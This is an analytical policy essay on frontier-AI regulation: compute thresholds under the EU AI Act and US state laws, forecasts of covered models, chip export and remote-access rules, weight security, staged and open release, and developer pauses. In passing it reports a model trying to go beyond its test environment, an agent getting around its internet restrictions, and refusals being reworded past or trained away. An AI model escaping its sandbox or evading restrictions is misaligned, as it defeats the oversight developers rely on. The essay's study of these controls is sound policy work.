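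California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents and publish certain information when they release a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act originally used spending on compute as its test for developers, but amendments replaced this with California's revenue figure. Illinois has its own frontier-model measure, SB 315, whose definitions may differ.

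The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it to the federal government. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, on the theory that these could be dangerous at a much smaller scale. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

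### Five models under three kinds of rule

The next table applies a parameter rule, a compute rule and a revenue rule to the same models. The parameter rule is hypothetical and sets its threshold at one trillion parameters. The compute rule uses both European thresholds, and the revenue rule uses California's $500 million threshold without its compute test. The distilled model is also hypothetical. It has three billion parameters, and a start-up trains it on two trillion tokens, some of them generated by a stronger model.

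| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 1 trillion parameters | Above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Developer's revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | no | yes | no | no in 2020, yes now |
| Switch-C | 8.2 × 10^22 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^23 (assumed) | yes | unclear | no | probably not |
| Kimi K3 | 9.7 × 10^24 (assumed) | yes | yes | borderline | not established |
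| Small distilled model | 3.6 × 10^22 (assumed) | no | no | no | no |

The range for Wu Dao 2.0 assumes that it was trained on 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3, and used between 0.1% and 10% of its parameters on each token. Even if it used all 1.75 trillion parameters on every token, training on that much text would take only 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The figure for Kimi K3 assumes that Moonshot trained it on the same 15.5 trillion tokens as Kimi K2.

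A threshold of a trillion parameters would cover Switch-C but not GPT-3, although GPT-3 took nearly four times as much compute to train. Lowering the threshold to a billion, as in the recital, would cover all five models. The revenue rule covers Switch-C because it belongs to Google, and it would cover any other Google model, whatever its size. In 2020 the rule would not have covered OpenAI, which then had the most capable language model.

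The compute rule works better, but it doesn't settle whether Kimi K3 is over the threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that estimates must be accurate to within 30%. With that margin, K3's training compute could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Later training could also bring K3 to the threshold. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life, so compute from later training is added to the total. If K3 took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, it would reach the threshold with another 3 × 10^23, about as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Moonshot says it used far more compute on post-training for K3.1 Pro than for K3, so the newer version may well have passed the threshold even if the original didn't.

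None of the five reaches 10^26. Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. The California and New York laws therefore don't cover K3, the largest open model of mid-2026, whatever Moonshot's revenue is.

### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models will exceed each threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute of the largest training run by multiplying expected hardware investment by the computation each dollar buys and by the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run's compute grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, and the cluster used for it costs $200 billion by 2030.

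Epoch AI then looks at how models' training compute has been distributed below that of the largest model since 2010. It adjusts this distribution for the number of models it expects within a factor of ten of the largest, simulates a set of models for each year and counts those above the threshold. The median scenario gives 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment stalls at $30 billion, gives 61, and an aggressive one with a trillion-dollar cluster gives 528. Epoch AI first assumed higher investment in the median and aggressive scenarios but reduced it because the training runs would have needed an implausible amount of electricity.

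Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This rate is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one weighted three times as heavily. They assume that in 2025 and 2026, 40% of the total goes to training models that are released, and 30% in later years. About 90% of this training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, as it did in 2023. They fill each size range with randomly drawn models until its compute is used up, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

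The table shows the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI's figures are for the start of the following year, assuming "by 2026" means the start of 2026.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26, Epoch AI | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 | – | over 200 |
| Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) | – |
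| Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) | – |

The forecasts are close for 2026, but by the end of 2027 Epoch AI's is about a year ahead. They aren't independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database covers the largest models well but misses many smaller ones. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable. Models the size of today's frontier models will be small by the standards of 2030, so the later forecasts probably miss many of them and are too low.

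Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. This is limited support, because they had used data from those same years to build the model. Their estimate for 2024 is better evidence, because they hadn't used that year's model counts. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24.

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 fit Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. Only two are above 10^26, and one of those estimates is speculative. No comparable total has been published for 2026. Even if a forecast is correct, counts based on public information could fall below it, because the leading laboratories publish so little. The Commission probably has better figures, because developers have to send it theirs.

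Neither forecast counts the models that the law covers. Some developers won't offer their models in Europe, and the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. But a company that heavily modifies a model can have its own duties under the Act, and the forecasts leave out these modified versions.

### Fixed lines and moving ones

Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that 23 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. They expect 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 by the end of 2028. A regulator that could oversee only about two dozen models would therefore have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, but the regulator would soon have to raise it again.

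The alternative is to define the threshold relative to the largest model. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest in training compute, Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. With a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, their medians imply 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The yearly number could still grow under the relative threshold, since the upper end of their 90% interval rises from 25 new models in 2025 to 35 in 2028.

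A relative threshold requires a reliable figure for the compute used to train the largest model, and the developer may keep that figure secret. If the largest model is Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of one tenth is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A larger model from a competitor could then raise the threshold while another developer is planning its training run. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, which would help, although developers often plan further ahead.

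The more serious objection is that a model doesn't become harmless when someone releases a larger one. Kimi K3 would be well below a threshold of 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP on any plausible token count, yet it can help users develop exploits. Developers also keep getting more from the same compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, a 10^25 FLOP training run achieves as much as a run of 3 to 28 × 10^25 FLOP did two years earlier. The compute threshold would therefore need to fall over time if the law targets a fixed level of danger, but rise if it targets the newest and least understood models.

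The AI Act mixes the two aims. Its compute threshold is fixed, but it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this standard will change over time. Mistral could therefore notify the Commission that Large 4 was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and still argue that it isn't among the most advanced models. Large 4's test results would support that argument because they trail those of some Chinese open models.

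The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare their companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change in April, when tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

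Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the threshold twice a year, which seems the best compromise. Developers would know the current figure when they plan a run, and the regulator could still keep up with new models. At each review, officials could also consider smaller models with dangerous abilities, which a formula tied to the largest model would automatically exclude.

### Ways around a compute threshold

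Distillation lets a developer benefit from computation that somebody else paid for. The Commission's guidelines address this by counting the compute a developer uses to generate training text, even text it later discards, though not text that is already public. artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises these rules. For the hypothetical three-billion-parameter model, suppose a teacher the size of Kimi K3 writes 100 billion of the tokens. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the writing takes:

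2 × (104 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

Adding the training itself brings the total to 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, still below even the 10^23 threshold. The huge amount of compute used to train the teacher doesn't count. The developer can't do this calculation if the teacher is a closed model, because it doesn't know how many active parameters the teacher has. Erben and colleagues propose a criterion that would exclude the compute used to generate text, and they note that an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote the text. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the Act lists generating such text among the activities that should count. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

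A threshold on training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. The same model may be safe with a little computation per answer and dangerous with a lot. A regulator could test models at their highest setting, but it couldn't tell from the training threshold which models to test.

Fine-tuning by other companies is harder to regulate. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K3, by the same assumption as above, that threshold is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level. The rule exempts ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own data, but also anyone who trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes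 a tiny fraction of that compute.

Developers can also misreport their training compute. Erben and colleagues want them to calculate it twice, once from the hardware and once from the model's design, so that officials can compare the results. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That would have cast suspicion on DeepSeek-V2, whose compute Epoch AI's method overestimated by a factor of 4.6 based on its test scores. A good score can therefore justify questions without proving that the developer's report is false.

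A foreign developer can avoid the AI Act by staying out of the European market. Posting a model's weights on a public download site open to Europeans normally counts as entering that market. But if the developer clearly excludes distribution and use in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the European Commission holds that company responsible as the model's provider, and the company may have to document and evaluate a model it didn't train.

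Some licences excluded users by location before 2026. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, from November 2024, doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta's terms for Llama 4, from April 2025, withhold the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. The reported conditions on two 2026 models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4, concern commercial use rather than location. Tencent's newer licences are the obvious place to look for a 2026 example. Exclusion clauses do little to stop Europeans from downloading the weights, just as Meta's terms didn't stop Chinese military researchers from using Llama.

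Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. Kumar and Manning cite the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argue that compute can identify models worth a closer look, after which officials should rely on tests. This is convincing where the law provides for that closer look. In the EU, a developer can contest the presumption if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. Kimi K3 would be a reasonable candidate for designation if its compute turns out to be just under the threshold. California's SB 53 doesn't let officials add a model below 10^26 operations. A state agency will recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

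## Choosing controls when many developers hold capable models

A legal threshold determines which models a law covers. Governments and developers still have to choose what to do about those models, and some controls stop working once enough organisations hold a capable model. The table lists the main options in order of when they take effect.

| When it acts | Control | What it assumes about the holders | Sign of failure |
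|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | limits on chips | few suppliers of chips, any number of would-be developers | a restricted developer completes very large training runs |
| During development | security of weights and methods | few holders, all of them secure | a rival has the same model, or nobody notices the theft |
| At release | closed weights, staged access | nobody else publishes an equal model | an equal model appears for download |
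| After release | patches, screening and other defences in society | nothing, since attackers will get the model anyway | attacks succeed through flaws that defenders already knew about |

Agreements among developers can apply at any of these stages. They come last here because they depend most directly on how many developers there are.

### Before training: chips

Training a frontier-scale model takes thousands of specialised chips. A few American companies design nearly all of the best ones, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. The United States can therefore limit who trains large models abroad without knowing anything about the models, and it has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. These controls do little to stop people from downloading a finished model and using it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

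In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its export rules for older chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter may ship no more than half as many to China and Macau as to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. The main technical limit is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each value it works on. An H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at about 40,000, are far over the limit.

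A second rule, in force since 19 November, deals with rented chips. Chinese companies had been renting time in other countries on chips they couldn't import. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes.

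Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and sustains 30% of that, 750 of them perform about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP a day.

| Training compute | Time on 750 H200s |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (the GPT-3-class line) | 5 days |
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 16 days |
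| 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP (Kimi K2) | 5 months |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's systemic-risk line) | 17 months |

A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a GPT-3-class model in a week, but hardly enough for a frontier-scale one. It could try to spread its work over several data centres. The rule counts the combined capacity of centres that share work as a unified whole, so it should cover a single training run split between sites. It may not cover separate experiments, or a company that answers customers' queries from several unconnected sites.

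The rule may also be open to a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it doubted that existing law already did.

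### Whether the chip controls slowed anyone

The best sign that the controls had an effect is the gap in training compute. On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, the largest Chinese model had about a thirteenth of the compute of Grok-3, the largest American one. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, that gap equals 22 months, much longer than the lag of 4 to 7 months that the UK's AI Security Institute measured on cyber tasks. Both figures make sense if Chinese developers were short of chips and made up for it with better methods, published research and distillation. But the Chinese compute figure is a low-precision estimate, and a shortage of money would produce the same gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had an obvious interest in blaming the ban, though he was also well placed to know what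 was holding the company back.

There is also good evidence that the chip controls leak. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules and Washington barred a year later. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Singh also reports an unconfirmed claim, made in a social-media post by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the companies might have rented the chips abroad before the November rule rather than smuggled them.

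China's own policy makes the effect of American controls even harder to isolate. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without publicly explaining why. Several large Chinese companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Beijing restricts imports to help its own chipmakers, so American controls had little to do with this shortage. If Chinese developers could use all 600,000 for one training run at the same efficiency, which would be difficult, they would match Grok-3's compute in a month.

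Chinese chips can train large models, but that doesn't make them a good substitute for Nvidia's. China Telecom said it trained TeleChat2-115B entirely on Chinese chips, and Huawei says it used 8,192 of its Ascend chips to train Pangu Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Some Ascend chips weren't entirely Chinese either, since the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component in one in 2024. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", but he was defending his government's policy.

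The controls have probably reduced how much compute Chinese developers can use, but done much less to keep them from reaching any particular level of capability, because each level takes less compute every year. The controls seem most useful for delaying Chinese developers. A Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on domestic chips would be clear evidence that they no longer cause even a delay.

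### During development: weights and methods

The cheapest way to get a model that another company has trained is to copy its weights. A closed model of Kimi K3's size, stored at four bits per parameter, would take up about 1.4 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about three hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. Limiting outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second would extend that to 13 days, giving the company more time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. Other measures include encrypting the weights, keeping them on few machines and requiring two people to approve access.

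In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They also defined five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable states, and they judged that no company could yet reach it without government help.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so at most two models on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 would have been above it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, as Morrison Foerster reports. The licence requirement would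 have stopped a company from sending weights to a customer abroad, but it wouldn't have prevented theft.

Security works best when few organisations hold a capability. Suppose that each of n holders has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that the losses are independent. The chance of at least one loss is then:

1 − 0.95^n

That is 14% for three holders and 46% for the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list. A single holder can also make the others' precautions pointless by publishing an equally capable model.

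Methods are harder to protect than weights because people can remember them and pass them on. Cottier thought that Google and DeepMind caught up sooner simply because they had learned that GPT-3 worked, and security measures don't stop competitors from learning that.

Security failures are also hard to detect, because a company may not notice a theft, and a rival's similar model could equally have come from distillation or independent work.

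### At release: why nobody can take weights back

A company that offers a model through its own servers can change it, limit it or switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them has a working copy that the company can't delete. They can share that copy or train it to stop refusing requests. A licence can forbid both, but it won't stop people who don't fear a lawsuit.

Staged access delays publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone. The developer first lets a few testers use the model, then paying customers, and publishes the weights last, if at all. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. Two researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the largest version in August, so even then the plan depended on what other developers did.

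Mistral Large 4 is a more recent case. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 without releasing the weights. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that cybersecurity experts and government authorities were to test a version with fewer safety restrictions before the planned release of the weights on 27 October. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* also says the weights would follow once the security tests were complete. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) dates the release to 29 October, 23 days after the preview.

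Mistral also kept training the model during those weeks. The table compares the two versions. The preview's score on the Cyber Index, a set of tests of how well a model finds and fixes security flaws, comes from Tom's Hardware, and the rest of the data comes from Mistral.

| Measure | Preview | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 28% | 41% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 50 | 51 |
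| Refusal of harmful cyber requests | 95% | 97% |

The outside tests described in Mistral's announcement mainly measured how useful the model was to defenders. Security vendors checked how well it reproduced and patched flaws, and the consultancy Booz Allen found that it detected vulnerabilities about as often as other leading models. For safety, Mistral gives its own figure, an average refusal rate of 96.6% on the cyber questions in three public tests. It isn't clear what the government authorities found, or whether any finding could have stopped the release. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters at the launch of the preview that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment and that the company had prevented it, so this wasn't discovered during the three weeks.

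The refusal rate is weak evidence of safety. If each rewording of a request had an independent 3.4% chance of getting through, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The rate also describes the model as released, before anyone has trained the refusals away. The model gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench in those weeks, so tests done early in October measured a weaker model. Kimi K3 refused 94% of the same questions, yet The Decoder reported that it helped testers develop exploits without resistance.

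The delay could hardly have kept much from attackers, because two Chinese models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 57 and 56 on the Cyber Index. Three weeks of testing is still better than none, and it would matter much more for a model clearly ahead of everything else available. For a test period to work as a control, the developer should freeze the model first, say in advance which result would stop the release, and let the testers publish their results.

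### Denying a capability or preparing for it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for denial in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want states to treat advanced AI somewhat as they treat the materials for weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track high-end chips, developers would guard their weights, and safeguards inside the models would stop terrorists from using them. They expect deterrence to restrain the great powers, because each state could sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead. Their argument is strongest for biological weapons, where one successful user could kill a great many people and a defence may take years to build.

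Helen Toner of CSET argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so more people can reach it each year, and a government that wanted to stop them would need ever more intrusive controls. But the leading companies usually get there first, at great expense. Everyone else can then see what is coming and has a limited period to prepare before the capability becomes common. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer.

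A rough calculation shows what such a buffer is worth. Suppose a leading model learns to exploit a new kind of software flaw, an open model can do the same 4 to 7 months later, and defenders need the first month to understand the problem. They then have 3 to 6 months to fix things. If they fix half of the remaining systems every h months, the share still exposed after w months is:

exposed share = 2^(−w/h)

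The values of h below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Kind of system | Time to fix half (h) | Exposed after a 4-month lag | Exposed after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers and phones that update themselves | 1 month | 13% | 2% |
| Well-run company servers | 2 months | 35% | 13% |
| Neglected servers | 6 months | 71% | 50% |
| Hospital and factory equipment | 24 months | 92% | 84% |

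Adaptation works well for the first row and badly for the last. Even a lag of two years would leave about half of the hospital and factory equipment exposed, so its owners would do better to disconnect or monitor it than to wait for patches. Planners should also assume the shorter lag, since they won't know in advance how long the lag will be.

A developer can extend the buffer by giving defenders access first. If security teams can use a model for two months before its public launch, they gain two months whatever the followers do. Chip controls and weight security also extend the buffer if they slow the followers. The two camps disagree less about tools than about what to rely on. A government that relies on denial has to maintain it for as long as the danger lasts, while one that relies on adaptation needs denial only until the defences are ready. Toner's approach seems more realistic for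 cyberattacks, where fixes exist and followers are months behind. It is less convincing for biology, where the length of the buffer can't be inferred from the lag measured in cyber.

The nuclear comparison is useful for chips, which, like enriched uranium, are physical, hard to make and possible to count. It doesn't work for model weights, because copying them leaves the original intact. A state that gives away uranium has less of it, and inspectors can weigh what remains. Models also have millions of ordinary users, whereas few people have a legitimate use for weapons-grade material. GPT-3-class models had probably reached six countries within about two years, while only nine states have nuclear weapons after eight decades.

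### The case for open release

Defenders need capable models too, and closed ones sometimes refuse to help them. To fix a flaw, a security team often must first prove that an attacker could use it. Tom's Hardware reports that on a test requiring this, Large 4's preview scored 82%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%. Both closed models declined some of the tasks, so their scores reflect their developers' rules more than their ability. With open weights, a hospital or ministry can also search its own code for flaws without sending it to another company, and researchers can check a developer's claims.

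A regulator considering an open release would do better to ask whether defences are ready for the level of capability it would make available to everyone. Supporters of open release often ask instead how much danger a new model adds to that from models already available. Large 4 probably adds little. But every developer can say the same of a model slightly better than the last, and the capability available to everyone still rises with each release.

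A single government can't control that level. Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models. A ban could keep the models out of American companies and agencies, but attackers would ignore it and people elsewhere would keep their copies.

### Pauses and agreements

Developers could also agree to pause. If each of n developers independently keeps to the pause with probability p, the chance that all of them do is p^n. The table uses n = 3 for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, n = 6 for the companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, and n = 12 for Epoch AI's list.

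| Developers | p = 90% | p = 95% | p = 99% | p needed for a 90% chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% | 96.5% |
| 6 | 53% | 74% | 94% | 98.3% |
| 12 | 28% | 54% | 89% | 99.1% |

Independence is a strong assumption. Developers watch each other, and a shared law or inspector would affect them all. If that makes them tend to comply or defect together, the chance that everyone complies is higher than p^n for the same p. But p probably falls as n grows, because each developer has more rivals to worry about. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model, any breach is also a failure, although a breach by a developer far behind the frontier might not matter much.

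The instruments of 2026 cover few of the developers that would have to take part.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How firmly | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | voluntary, with no legal force | all foreign developers, and American ones that didn't sign |
| US–China dialogue, announced in September | the two governments | a commitment to talk | the developers themselves, and all other governments |
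| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Anthropic and OpenAI, on outside evaluators only | public promises | everyone else |
| The laboratories' own pauses, August and September | the company that pauses | until that company decides to resume | all its rivals |

The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It doesn't require anyone to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and calls for global cooperation and industry coordination on the pace of progress. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed by itself only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match.

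The pauses had more immediate effect. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and in September it suspended most work involving tool use on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These cases show that a company will sometimes stop when its own systems misbehave, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for long or for a rival's benefit.

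The dialogue between Washington and Beijing was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) describes the accompanying plan for a safety channel. After the presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, so neither side has a text to hold the other to. Even a written agreement would cover only how armed forces use models, not how models are developed or released.

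Moonshot, DeepSeek, Mistral, Xiaomi and Z.ai, which made some of the largest open models of late 2026, have joined neither the accord nor the promises on evaluators. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed American executives' warnings about AI as self-serving, Cybernews reports. A pause among the American leaders could still delay the next jump in capability, and it would give more time to prepare if followers depend on the leaders' discoveries. To include the followers, governments would need a way to check compliance. Chips are the most practical place to start, because a large training run needs a data centre, and inspectors can check its equipment and electricity use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.
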